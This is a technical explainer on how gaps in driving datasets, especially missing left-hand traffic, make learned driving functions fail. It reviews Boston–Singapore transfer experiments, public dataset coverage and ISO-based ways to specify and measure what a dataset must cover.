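# Coverage gaps in driving datasets: how missing conditions, such as traffic on the other side of the road, make learned driving functions fail, and how to find and close them

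## Sides of the road, driving datasets and coverage

A learned driving function is software that performs part or all of the driving task and learns its behaviour from data, mostly recordings of people driving. A coverage gap is a condition that the function has to handle in use but that its training data, test data or both contain too rarely or not at all. For example, a company might train a function only on recordings from the United States and Germany, where vehicles keep to the right, and then use it in Britain, where they keep to the left. The function would then meet oncoming cars passing on its right, clockwise roundabouts and right turns across oncoming traffic, none of which were in its training data. Snow or an unfamiliar type of junction can also be a coverage gap. The side of the road is a convenient example because the rule is easy to state and affects almost every manoeuvre.

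In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy (the part of the software that picks the next movement) on human driving in Boston. They then tested it in a simulator on Singapore's left-hand roads with no further training (zero-shot transfer), and it reached its goal in 42% of the scenarios. The two cities also differ in road layout, so this result cannot be attributed to the side of the road alone. Such failures are not inevitable. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a policy that trained by driving against copies of itself, using only maps of American cities. It scored 0.747 for realism on Singapore's maps, against 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore.

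### Traffic side and steering-wheel side

In left-hand traffic, vehicles keep to the left side of the road. About 75 countries and territories, a little under a third of the total, drive on the left, and 165 drive on the right. Those that drive on the left have about a third of the world's people and a quarter of its roads.

"Left-hand drive" describes a vehicle with its steering wheel on the left. It is easily confused with "left-hand traffic", which means that vehicles keep to the left side of the road. Cars in left-hand traffic are usually right-hand drive, which puts the driver near the middle of the road, but this is only a market convention. Traffic in the Bahamas keeps left, yet most cars there have the wheel on the left because they come from the United States. Myanmar switched to driving on the right in 1970, but most of its cars are still used Japanese ones with the wheel on the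 right.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, plans a service in London, where traffic drives on the left. The Jaguars it brought there are left-hand-drive vehicles, according to Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout*.

Correct driving depends on which side of the road traffic uses, not on which side of the car the steering wheel is. The wheel's position only determines where a human sits and perhaps where someone mounts a camera. A "left-hand drive" tag in a fleet's records is therefore an unreliable indicator of right-hand traffic. Sorting recordings by that tag would group Waymo's London drives with its American ones, even though traffic in London keeps left.

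### How a function learns from recordings

Engineers build driving functions in two main ways. In a modular system, perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of lanes and road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, and planning chooses the vehicle's own path. An end-to-end system uses one network trained to go from sensor data to motion. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) calls the end-to-end approach a growing trend, and Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, describe the same shift among systems based on vision-language models, which take in both images and text.

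Either kind can learn by imitation. Imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning, trains the function to reproduce what human drivers did. Write o for what the function receives at a given moment and a for what the human driver did next. In the work by Wang and colleagues, o holds the vehicle's speed and goal together with nearby vehicles and lanes, and a is a small change in position and heading. In its common form, training then adjusts the function's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

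L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i)

Here π_θ(a_i | o_i) is the probability that the function gives to the human's action in recorded moment i, and the sum runs over all N recorded moments. A moment that nobody recorded adds no term to the sum. If every recording comes from right-hand roads, two functions that behave identically on those roads get the same L, even if they behave very differently on left-hand roads. Training on L therefore does not favor the better one, and how the function drives in London is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

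Testing can miss the fault for a similar reason. Developers normally divide their recordings into a training set, from which the function learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure it. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of models that generate driving video, follows the usual method. It uses 85% of the material for training, 5% for validation during development and 10% for testing, split by trip so that each part keeps the same mix of countries. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model has learned its data, but a country missing from the training set is also missing from the test set. If one test scenario in a hundred takes place in left-hand traffic and the function fails it, the overall score drops by at most one percentage point. If the test set has no such scenario, the failure doesn't affect the score. Scoring each slice separately (a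 slice is the part of a dataset that shares some property, such as all left-hand scenes) would expose the failure in the first case but not in the second, because there would be no left-hand scenes to score.

Missing conditions can only be identified if the required conditions are defined. For a driving function, the operational design domain (ODD) defines the roads, places, weather and traffic in which it is meant to work. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) apply this idea to datasets, using trucks and trams as examples. They compare a defined ODD, derived from what a vehicle will have to do, with the recorded ODD, which is everything the sensors captured, and use the difference to decide what to record next. They count the vehicle and its sensors as part of the recorded ODD because cameras mounted high on a truck give a different view of the same street.

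The usual unit for such comparisons is the scenario, a short stretch of driving described by its road, its road users, their movements and the surrounding conditions. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018) adopts a definition of a scene as a single snapshot. Coverage is the share of the specified conditions, or combinations of conditions, for which a dataset contains enough examples. An ODD with two traffic sides, three kinds of junction and two light conditions (day and night) has 12 combinations. A dataset recorded only in countries that drive on the right can include at most six of them, so its coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many hours of driving it contains.

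A dataset's size is also a weak guide to its coverage within a single country. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reports that straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, one of the most widely used datasets. Collecting more hours in the same proportions would mostly add straight driving.

### What the public datasets contain

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) lists the locations and sizes of thirty driving datasets besides its own. Only six of those entries name a place with left-hand traffic: nuScenes and nuPlan (both Singapore), Oxford RobotCar, two Indian sets, and UDRIVE, a study of ordinary drivers in six European countries including the UK. A few others, such as OpenDV-2K, which covers 40 or more countries, probably include left-hand traffic without naming where it was recorded.

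Most figures in the table below come from that compilation. The nuPlan figures come from the dataset's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), and the PhysicalAI-AV figures come from a page by its publisher, NVIDIA, *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026). The side of the road is inferred from the country.

| Dataset | Where recorded | Traffic side | Size | Source |
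|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | right | 6 h | Alam and colleagues |
| Waymo Open (perception) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | right | 2,030 segments, 11.3 h | Alam and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 (sensor) | six US cities | right | 1,000 logs, 4.2–5.6 h | Alam and colleagues |
| BDD100K | United States | right | 1,111 h | Alam and colleagues |
| ONCE | China | right | 144 h | Alam and colleagues; country from Ma and colleagues |
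| nuScenes | Boston; Singapore | both | 1,000 scenes, 5.6 h | Alam and colleagues |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas; Singapore | both | 1,282 h, of which 128 h with sensor data | *Towards learning-based planning* |
| Oxford RobotCar | Oxford, UK | left | about 1,000 km | Alam and colleagues |
| IDD-X | Hyderabad region, India | left | 85 h | Alam and colleagues |
| IDD-CRS | India | left | 90 h | Alam and colleagues |
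| ZOD | 14 European countries | no breakdown | 9.7 h of video | Alam and colleagues |
| OpenDV-2K | at least 40 countries | no breakdown | 2,059 h | Alam and colleagues |
| PhysicalAI-AV | 25 countries | no breakdown; perhaps right only | 1,727 h | NVIDIA |
| NATIX | 28 countries in Europe and North America, and Japan | both | 5,500 h, of which 100 h public in August 2026 | *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* |
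| CROWD | 238 countries and territories | both | 36,204 h | Alam and colleagues |

Driving data from countries that drive on the left do exist. Besides the sets in the table, Ma and colleagues use CoVLA from Japan and LingoQA from the UK. Four of the six countries in their benchmark drive on the left, and they describe the six as the largest group of regions for which they could find sufficiently diverse public data.

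Much of the research on planning and on vision-language models, however, uses nuScenes or nuPlan, whose only left-hand traffic data comes from Singapore. Ma and colleagues list ten earlier benchmarks for driving models. Eight combine Singapore with the United States and two use only China, so Singapore is the only left-hand country in any of them. A function's result on the left-hand part of such a benchmark therefore also reflects Singapore's road layout, climate and driving manners, and the data provides no way to separate these from the effect of the traffic side.

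PhysicalAI-AV covers 25 countries but may contain no left-hand traffic. When NVIDIA announced the dataset, it promised clips from the United States and two dozen European countries, and Kroth and colleagues also give the regions as Europe and the US. A third-party summary, TrustThink's *Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles*, says that about half the data comes from the US and half from 24 countries of the European Union. Three of the Union's 27 members (Ireland, Cyprus and Malta) drive on the left, and the other 24 drive on the right. If the summary is right, the whole dataset could therefore be right-hand traffic. A developer who wants to train for Britain or Japan should check the country field of each clip before relying on the dataset. Sources also differ on the number of clips. NVIDIA gives 310,895 clips of 20 seconds, which matches the advertised 1,727 hours, while *ReDrive* (2026) counts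 306,152, or about 1,701 hours.

CROWD has by far the widest reach, and its hours by country give a rough estimate of how much left-hand driving it contains. Three of its ten largest contributors, Australia, the UK and Indonesia, drive on the left, and together they supply about 4,470 hours, or 12% of the total. The other seven drive on the right and supply 48%, so the left-hand share of the whole dataset is between 12% and 52%. Even 12% is more hours than most driving datasets contain in total. The hours are unevenly spread, with London alone accounting for 80% of the British footage. CROWD consists of links to YouTube dashcam videos, with automatically detected objects and their tracks. It does not record the driver's actions, which imitation learning also needs, so a developer would have to estimate them from the video.

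### Why recordings cluster in a few places

Of the 191 datasets in the world map of *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, 40 come from the United States, 24 from Germany and 16 from China. Another 35 come from simulators. Individual datasets also cover few places. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that datasets that report their countries cover an average of 1.80 each, and that only five of 78 datasets explicitly include rural areas. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* had already found in 2019 that nearly every dataset came from a single city, usually around a university campus or a company site. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) still places the dominant benchmarks in a handful of American and European cities and Singapore.

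Part of the explanation is that datasets are often by-products of test fleets, which drive where the company already has staff, maps and a business reason to go. The company behind nuPlan recorded on the typical routes of its robotaxis, for example between the hotels and casinos of the Las Vegas Strip, which it had mapped beforehand. San Francisco and Phoenix, two of the three places in the Waymo perception set, are also cities where Waymo runs its service.

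Permits probably also affect where companies record driving data, though indirectly. Eastern Eye reported in January 2026 that Waymo had had people driving its cars around London for two months to familiarise the system with things like British zebra crossings, although the government had not yet passed the secondary legislation that a driverless service requires. But few companies will pay for vehicles, maps and labels in a city where they see no prospect of a service.

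Labelling, the work of marking every vehicle, pedestrian and other object in the sensor data, adds to the cost of a dataset. Labelling nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost 100,000 dollars, according to *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. The dataset holds 5.6 hours of driving, so each hour took roughly 1,400 hours and 18,000 dollars to label, which makes adding a second country expensive.

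Software can now do much of the labelling. The original proposal, *NuPlan* (2021), already relied on automatic labels for other road users' movements, which helps explain how the dataset could grow to more than 200 times the length of nuScenes. Storage then becomes the bottleneck. nuPlan's full sensor data take up more than 200 terabytes, and the company released them for only a tenth of the hours. Privacy rules add to the expense, especially for long recordings of ordinary drivers, which Alam and colleagues describe as costly to make and often hard to share.

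Most of these costs recur in every new place. Wang and colleagues write that companies usually expand a service city by city. They record human driving in the new city, then fine-tune the existing policy, which means continuing its training on the new recordings. Wang and colleagues call this process slow and expensive. A company that expands to a place where traffic drives on the other side of the road has to go through it when its old recordings are least like the new traffic.

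## How a missing side of the road makes learned driving functions fail

### What training leaves undecided

The training loss L has one term for every recorded moment. Grouping those terms by driving condition makes the effect of a missing condition easy to see. Write s for a condition, such as left-hand traffic, p_train(s) for its share of the recorded moments, and e_s(θ) for the function's average error in those moments. The loss is then a sum over conditions:

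L(θ) = Σ p_train(s) · e_s(θ)

The error that passengers and other road users experience is the same kind of sum, but with the shares that the vehicle meets in use:

R(θ) = Σ p_use(s) · e_s(θ)

Minimising L in the hope of making R small is called empirical risk minimisation. It works to the extent that the recordings resemble the roads where the vehicle will drive. If every recording comes from the United States and the vehicle will drive in Britain, p_train(left) is 0 and p_use(left) is 1. Training then reduces only e_right, but R equals e_left.

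Having a small share of left-hand driving in the data is a much milder problem than having none. If left-hand moments make up 1% of the data, lowering e_left by one unit reduces the loss as much as lowering e_right by about 0.01. Training will mostly improve right-hand driving, but it will also reduce the left-hand error. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary losses give every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers usually multiply how often something happens by how severe it is. To make training reduce the left-hand error more, developers can account for severity by giving important examples a larger weight or sampling them more often. Either method multiplies p_train(s) by some number, which has no effect when p_train(s) is zero.

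The function's behaviour on a left-hand road depends on which rule it learned from the right-hand recordings, and many rules fit those recordings equally well. One is to keep about 1.75 metres to the right of the road's centre. Another is to stay in the lane whose direction matches the route, and a third is to follow the vehicle ahead. On an ordinary American two-lane road, all three put the car in the same place. On a British road, keeping right of the centre puts the car in the oncoming lane, matching the lane direction puts it in the correct one, and following the vehicle ahead works only if there is one. A trained network probably mixes such cues, so it may keep right on one street and not on the next.

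This may be why the policy in *TerraZero* drove about as realistically in Singapore as one that had trained there. Its simulator stores the legal direction of travel in each lane's geometry and penalises vehicles whose heading departs from it, so the same check works for left-hand and right-hand traffic. Training with that penalty favours the lane-direction rule over the keep-right rule, even if every map is American. The result can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the training also randomised the traffic, the vehicles and the rewards.

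### New scenes, and old scenes that need a new action

Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. Two kinds are worth separating when the side of traffic changes.

In one kind, the inputs are new but the correct action stays the same. Blurred camera images are an example, since a car should brake for the same pedestrian whether or not the picture is sharp. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested SparseDrive-S, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes images with artificial motion blur. The planner's collision rate was 0.37%, compared with 0.14% on the normal images. Low light made almost no difference (0.145%), so an unusual input doesn't always cause a failure.

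In the other kind, the input is familiar but the correct action has changed. An empty country road without markings can look the same in France and Ireland, but the car should drive on the right in France and on the left in Ireland. In the notation of the loss, the frequency of the input, p(o), has hardly changed, but the action a good driver takes given that input, p(a | o), has changed.

A common way to handle new inputs is to reweight the old data by multiplying each example's loss by p_use(o)/p_train(o). If a dataset has a little snow and the vehicle will drive in a snowy country, the snow scenes count for more. For the empty road this ratio is about one, so reweighting has almost no effect. Raising the weight by hand would make the learned function worse, because every old recording of that road shows a driver keeping right.

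In *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) give examples of driving rules and customs that differ between US cities. Drivers may turn right on a red light in San Francisco but not in New York City. In Pittsburgh, a driver setting off at a green light will often meet an oncoming car turning left first, a local custom called the "Pittsburgh left". They argue that training one model on many places without giving it the location is an ill-posed problem with ambiguous samples.

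The effect of this ambiguity depends on how the function is trained. Suppose that a share q of the recordings of an empty road come from left-hand countries, and that everyone drives 1.75 metres from the centre on the local side. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the average position, 1.75 × (1 − 2q) metres to the right of the centre. With 10% left-hand data that is 1.4 metres to the right, and with 50% it is the middle of the road. If training minimises the absolute error, which Zhu and colleagues describe as standard in imitation learning, the best prediction is the median, so the car stays 1.75 metres to the right as long as left-hand recordings are a minority. A function that assigns probabilities to a set of possible movements, like the policy of Wang and colleagues, would give the left side a probability of q, even though the correct probability in any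 one country is 0 or 1.

Adding left-hand recordings therefore helps only if the input shows which side of the road traffic uses. Zhu and colleagues supply the region as an extra input. Lane arrows, road signs, parked cars and other traffic can also indicate the side, and most city streets have several of these. The ambiguity is worst where such clues are missing, such as on a narrow lane at night.

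### Faults in each part of the driving task

The most direct fault is in lane position, as Wang and colleagues show by testing a policy trained in Boston in Singapore scenes, and the reverse. In a Singapore scene, two vehicles controlled by the Boston-trained policy approached each other on the correct, left-hand sides of the road, then drifted right, towards the opposing lane, and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. In a Boston scene, the Singapore-trained policy steered a vehicle left into the oncoming lane, where it hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of that nine-second scene, three of the four vehicles under the policy's control had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal.

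Prediction can fail even if the vehicle's own position is correct. In right-hand traffic, oncoming cars pass on the left. Recordings of such traffic contain few cars that approach on the right, and those cars are usually making a manoeuvre such as overtaking or turning into a driveway. A predictor trained only on these recordings may forecast that an ordinary oncoming car in London is about to cross the vehicle's path, and the planner may then brake unnecessarily. The predictor may also assign too little probability to the path the car actually takes.

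Drivers normally make U-turns to the left in right-hand traffic and to the right in left-hand traffic, so a predictor's error on right U-turns gives some indication of how well it handles manoeuvres typical of left-hand traffic. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) trained a predictor called MTR on nuScenes, and its error was 8.13 on right U-turns and 2.58 on straight paths (roughly the distance in metres between the predicted and the real end point). Adding two much larger American datasets cut the right U-turn error to 2.98. Both U-turn figures are uncertain because U-turns are very rare in all of these datasets, but they suggest that right-hand data can teach a predictor something about movements that are more common in left-hand traffic.

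When a driver waits to join a main road, the cars in the nearest lane come from the left in right-hand traffic and from the right in left-hand traffic. A function that learned to check mainly the left in right-hand traffic could therefore pull out in front of oncoming cars in left-hand traffic.

The path of a turn also depends on which side of the road traffic uses. Many planners receive a command such as "turn left" and then choose a path. In Boston, a left turn is a wide arc across the oncoming lane, while in Singapore it is a tight one close to the kerb. A planner that drove Boston's left turn in Singapore would end up in the oncoming lane of the side street. Turns also have little effect on an average score because they are rare. In the nuScenes validation set that Yasarla and colleagues use, the vehicle has to turn in only 689 of about 6,000 samples.

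Vehicles entering a clockwise roundabout give way to traffic from the right. Kerbs, arrows and circulating cars give a learned driving function strong clues against the most dramatic fault, turning the wrong way. But the function could easily go round in the correct direction and still look for a gap on the wrong side. The transfer studies barely measure either fault. Feng and colleagues, for example, sort paths into eight types, including U-turns, but have no separate type for roundabouts.

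Signs mostly belong to the first kind of shift, where the input is new. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar sign that requires a vehicle to stop. Because the training data contained no similar signs, the perception network may misread it, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the error does no harm. A developer can add examples of the new sign without contradicting the old ones. A change in where signs stand is harder to fix, because a function may have learned to link signs on the right-hand kerb to its own lane.

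### How small errors grow

In an open-loop test, the software compares the function's planned path with a recording of a human driver, and each new comparison starts from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the function drives, so each of its errors changes the situation it has to handle next.

As an invented example, suppose a function updates its path ten times a second and adds a new sideways error of 1 centimetre each time. If it also corrects 5% of its deviation at every step, the deviation levels off at 20 centimetres, which is harmless. If it corrects nothing, the car is 90 centimetres off after nine seconds. If the unfamiliar position makes the function steer slightly further away, adding 2% to the deviation at each step, the car is about 2.5 metres off after nine seconds, enough to leave its lane.

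A driving function that learned to keep right can pass a stability check and still steer a car towards oncoming traffic on a left-hand road. The car may be correctly placed in the left lane, but the function treats that position as a deviation of about 3.5 metres. Correcting 5% of the deviation at each step would move the car 2.7 metres to the right in three seconds, which is roughly how long the vehicles in the head-on examples took to collide.

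One error can also lead to another of a different type. In another Singapore scene from Wang and colleagues, the Boston policy failed to steer right around a stationary vehicle and hit it after 2.8 seconds. It then turned right when it needed to steer left to avoid the next obstacle, which it hit after 8 seconds. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of what to do just after a collision, so the first error put the policy in a situation that its training data barely covered.

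### Transfer tests between Boston and Singapore

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed closed-loop test of switching sides of the road. They took 4,000 nine-second scenarios from each city in nuPlan, using 3,200 for training, which is only eight hours of data per city, and 800 for testing. Their imitation policy uses the vehicle's speed, its goal, and the nearby vehicles and lanes, but no camera images, to choose a movement ten times a second. A vehicle succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal before the nine seconds end.

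The realism score in the table below measures how closely simulated driving matches recorded driving in the same place. A higher score means a closer match. For the mirrored rows, Wang and colleagues reflected the test scenes, so traffic drives on the right in Singapore and on the left in Boston.

| Policy trained in | Tested in | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.77% | 0.7022 |
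| Boston | Singapore | 42.25% | 0.6795 |
| Boston | Singapore, mirrored | 43.96% | 0.6756 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.49% | 0.7011 |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.67% | 0.6585 |
| Singapore | Boston, mirrored | 38.20% | 0.6278 |

The fairest comparison is between two policies in the same city, since one city may be harder to drive in. In Singapore, the Boston policy's success rate was 13.2 percentage points lower than the local policy's. In Boston, the Singapore policy's success rate was 19.1 points lower than the local policy's. Both policies also failed more than 44% of the time in their home cities, so the change of city made already weak policies worse.

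The causes of failure after each move were as follows:

| Move | Left the road only | Collided only | Both | Ran out of time | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 33.3% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 20.5% | 57.7% |
| Singapore to Boston | 18.8% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 33.3% | 63.3% |

Leaving the road was the largest problem in Singapore, and running out of time was the largest in Boston. Collisions played a part in only 3.9% of outcomes in Singapore and 11.2% in Boston, which seems low for cars that tended to drive on the wrong side. One reason is that many scenes were nearly empty. The median Singapore test scene began with three vehicles, and typically only half of the vehicles in a scene were moving.

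The other reason is that the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so all of them had the same habit. Two cars that both keep right in Singapore can pass each other safely once they have both crossed over, but on a real Singapore street the other drivers would stay on the left. The low collision figures in the main test are therefore not evidence that a right-hand policy would be reasonably safe in left-hand traffic. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which the policy controlled one vehicle and the others followed their recorded paths. Success rates were lower, which they attribute to the recorded vehicles not responding to the one under test.

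The success measure also misses much of this behaviour because it has no term for driving on the wrong side. The simulator lets a vehicle continue after colliding or leaving the road, so a car could drive most of the way in the oncoming lane, even hit something, and still succeed by reaching its goal. A car that stayed in the oncoming lane and passed 3 metres to one side of its goal would probably count as having run out of time. Some of the 20.5% and 33.3% in that column could therefore be wrong-side driving, but the breakdown does not list it separately. The goal also gives the policy a hint about which side to drive on, because it lies where the human driver ended up, normally on the correct side.

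### How much of the loss comes from the side of the road

Reflecting the test scenes put each policy back on the side of the road it was trained on, but with the other city's layout, and this recovered little of the loss. The Boston policy's success in mirrored Singapore rose by 1.7 points, about 13% of its shortfall against the local policy. The Singapore policy gained 1.5 points in mirrored Boston, about 8% of its shortfall. Wang and colleagues conclude that road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density matter more than the side of the road.

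They also tested a move from Boston to Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right. Their adaptation method, NOMAD, continues a policy's training in a simulator built from the new city's map. It improved the Boston policy in Pittsburgh about as much as it improved policies that had changed sides, so there was a similar amount to fix even without a change of side. In one of their Singapore examples, the Boston policy drove two vehicles off the road within 2.4 seconds. The lanes were narrower than those it had trained on, and the same failure could happen on either side of the road.

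I would not read the mirror test as showing that 90% of the problem lies elsewhere, though.

Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these gains. If the 800 test scenarios are independent trials, the standard error of each success rate is about 1.75 points, as large as the gains. The true effect of mirroring could be zero or several points.

The realism scores unexpectedly fell after mirroring, slightly in Singapore and by 0.03 in Boston, although the policies were back on their familiar side. Perhaps the conversion, which also had to reverse the orientation of the road edges, introduced some artefact into the mirrored scenes. If so, the artefact may have made driving harder, and the success rates would understate the effect of switching sides of the road.

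The result is harder to generalise because the policies were weak. A car that runs off a narrow road after two seconds fails whichever side it tends to drive on, so correcting the side doesn't help. If a policy handled narrow lanes and odd junctions well, the side might account for most of its remaining failures. Larger models may be this capable, but coverage gaps still affect them. Wang and colleagues cite the British developer Wayve, whose large models transferred directly to cities close to their training data but needed local recordings where traffic patterns were distinctly different.

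Feng and colleagues trained a small predictor, AutoBot, on 10,000 samples from each of three nuPlan cities and tested it in all three. AutoBot predicts six possible paths for a vehicle over the next six seconds. Its score (lower is better) is the distance in metres between the real end point and the closest predicted one, plus a penalty of at most 1 if AutoBot gave that path a low probability.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
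|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The predictor from Singapore had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues say is expected because Singapore drives on the left. The table supports this only in part, because the Boston predictor did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1), where traffic drives on the same side as in Boston, than in Singapore (3.4).

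Comparing predictors within each American city is more informative. Replacing the local predictor with the other American city's raises the error by 1.7 in Pittsburgh and 0.5 in Boston. Using Singapore's predictor instead adds another 0.8 in both cities. That increase reflects the traffic side and everything else that sets Singapore apart from an American city, so 0.8 is a rough upper estimate of the effect of the traffic side in this experiment.

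Moving from one American dataset to another can increase error just as much. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on Waymo's motion data and tested it on Argoverse 2, the error was 3.63, compared with 2.08 for a version trained on Argoverse 2.

End-to-end planners, which work from camera images, show a similar loss. Yasarla and colleagues trained two of them on one nuScenes city and tested them in the other, before and after fine-tuning on data from the test city. The open-loop tests covered the next three seconds.

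| Planner and move | Path error before | Path error after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.544 m | 0.174% | 0.114% |
| SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 m | 0.671 m | 0.241% | 0.122% |
| VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 m | 1.193 m | 0.430% | 0.263% |
| VAD-T, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 m | 1.105 m | 0.224% | 0.190% |

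Local data cut SparseDrive-S's path error by 40% in Singapore and 34% in Boston. VAD-T's path error fell by only about 4%, but its collisions in Singapore fell by 39%. A planner can evidently become much less likely to hit something while staying about as far from the human path on average, so path error alone is a poor measure of how a change of city affects a planner.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for Singapore by district. A SparseDrive planner trained only on Boston had a path error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston. In Singapore, the figures were 1.06 metres and 0.45% in One-North, 1.08 metres and 0.10% in Queenstown, and 1.32 metres and 0.51% in Holland Village. Both measures were worse in all three districts than in Boston, as one would expect if the traffic side matters. But the collision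 rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown, and the traffic side alone can't explain that difference because it is the same in both districts.

These open-loop figures probably understate how much the side of the road matters. Each plan starts from the position of a human who was already driving on the correct side, and continuing along the same path for three seconds on a straight road is usually right. SparseDrive-S also receives the vehicle's current motion as an input, which makes that path even easier to predict. A learned tendency to keep right would show mainly in turns, or after the function had been driving long enough to drift across the road.

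## Specifying what the data must cover and counting what they do cover

Testing a policy in Singapore after training it in Boston can show that its training data lacked something, but not what was missing. To find out, a developer needs to list the conditions that the function will meet in use and count how often each one occurs in the recordings. Making the list is the harder part, because a condition left off it won't be counted.

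### From an ODD to a list of attributes

Most of the car industry uses the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The definition doesn't specify how detailed an ODD must be. "Urban roads in Britain, by day and night, in dry weather or rain" would satisfy it, but a developer can't count what the data cover from that description alone. The developer first has to turn it into a set of attributes, each with a short list of values, so that every recorded scenario gets one value for each attribute.

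Published taxonomies supply most of the attributes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one for ODDs (ISO 34503, 2023) and one for scenario categories (ISO 34504, 2024). According to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), a developer who follows ISO 34503 when writing the ODD can take matching labels, called tags, from ISO 34504. ISO revises these standards, so a dataset specification should name the editions it follows.

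Another starting point is a six-layer model, which *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) uses for city driving. The first two layers cover roads, lanes and signs. The other four cover temporary changes to the road, moving road users, the environment (such as weather) and digital information.

A short list for the running example might look like this:

| Attribute | Values | Where a developer can get the value |
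|---|---|---|
| Traffic side | left, right | the recording's position and the local traffic law |
| Steering-wheel side | left, right | the vehicle's record |
| Road | straight, roundabout, signalled junction, unsignalled junction | a map |
| Light | day, night | time and position |
| Weather | dry, rain | weather records or the camera |

Traffic side and steering-wheel side need separate entries because neither determines the other, as Waymo's Jaguars in London and Myanmar's used Japanese cars show. The steering-wheel side is worth recording because a human driver who sits nearer the kerb may place the car differently in its lane, and imitation learning would copy that difference.

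Recording the country where data was collected doesn't replace recording which side of the road traffic uses. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how specifications for large automotive datasets often set the distance or volume of data to collect in different countries, so that the data represent different driving rules. But a developer could meet a quota of 25 countries without recording any left-hand traffic, as NVIDIA may have done with PhysicalAI-AV. Country codes can also mislead, because traffic keeps left in the US Virgin Islands and Hong Kong but right in the mainland United States and mainland China.

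The list must also distinguish manoeuvres that share a name. Combining turn direction with the side of the road traffic drives on gives four manoeuvres, and American recordings contain only two of them. If the list included only "left turn" and "right turn", American recordings would appear to cover Britain too, because they contain plenty of both.

The list will always leave things out, however long it becomes. In Abrecht and colleagues' example of a junction, a description of the lanes, signals and road users may be enough for a planner, but a camera network is also sensitive to light, colours and textures, and the possibilities at the level of pixels are practically infinite. They suggest using the ODD to decide where and when to record, and letting the unlisted details vary by chance. This works for details that vary within the recording area, such as the colour of cars, but it can't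 cover left-hand traffic if every recording comes from a country that drives on the right.

An ODD can also be wrong about the roads. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish it from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle actually meets. An ODD for American cities might specify that traffic always keeps right, but at a diverging diamond interchange, a junction design found in many states, both directions cross over and briefly drive on the left. A dataset could cover the written ODD completely and contain no such junction.

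### What standards and AMLAS require of a dataset

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the system has broken down. In its causal model, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, a triggering condition exposes a weakness in a component, the component's output is then inadequate, and this may lead to hazardous behaviour. For a function trained only in the United States, the weakness could be a learned habit of keeping right. A road with left-hand traffic would trigger it, the output would be a path in the oncoming lane, and the hazard would be a head-on collision. Working through such chains helps a developer find attributes that belong on the list.

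The standard also deals with scenarios nobody has thought of. Developers have to validate that the remaining risk from them is acceptable and keep monitoring the system once it is on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from it that developers use to derive requirements for a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete dataset has all its required data and metadata filled in, and it covers the intended inputs, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. For example, they consider a dataset without night scenes incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night. The dataset in the running example is incomplete in the same way, because it has no scenes of left-hand traffic and the vehicle will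 drive in it.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has separate steps for verifying and validating a dataset. Verification compares the dataset with its written requirements, and validation assesses whether it is fit for its intended use. If the requirements don't specify which side of the road traffic drives on, a dataset collected entirely in the United States could pass verification for a British service. Validation could still catch the mistake, but only if it included realistic British scenarios.

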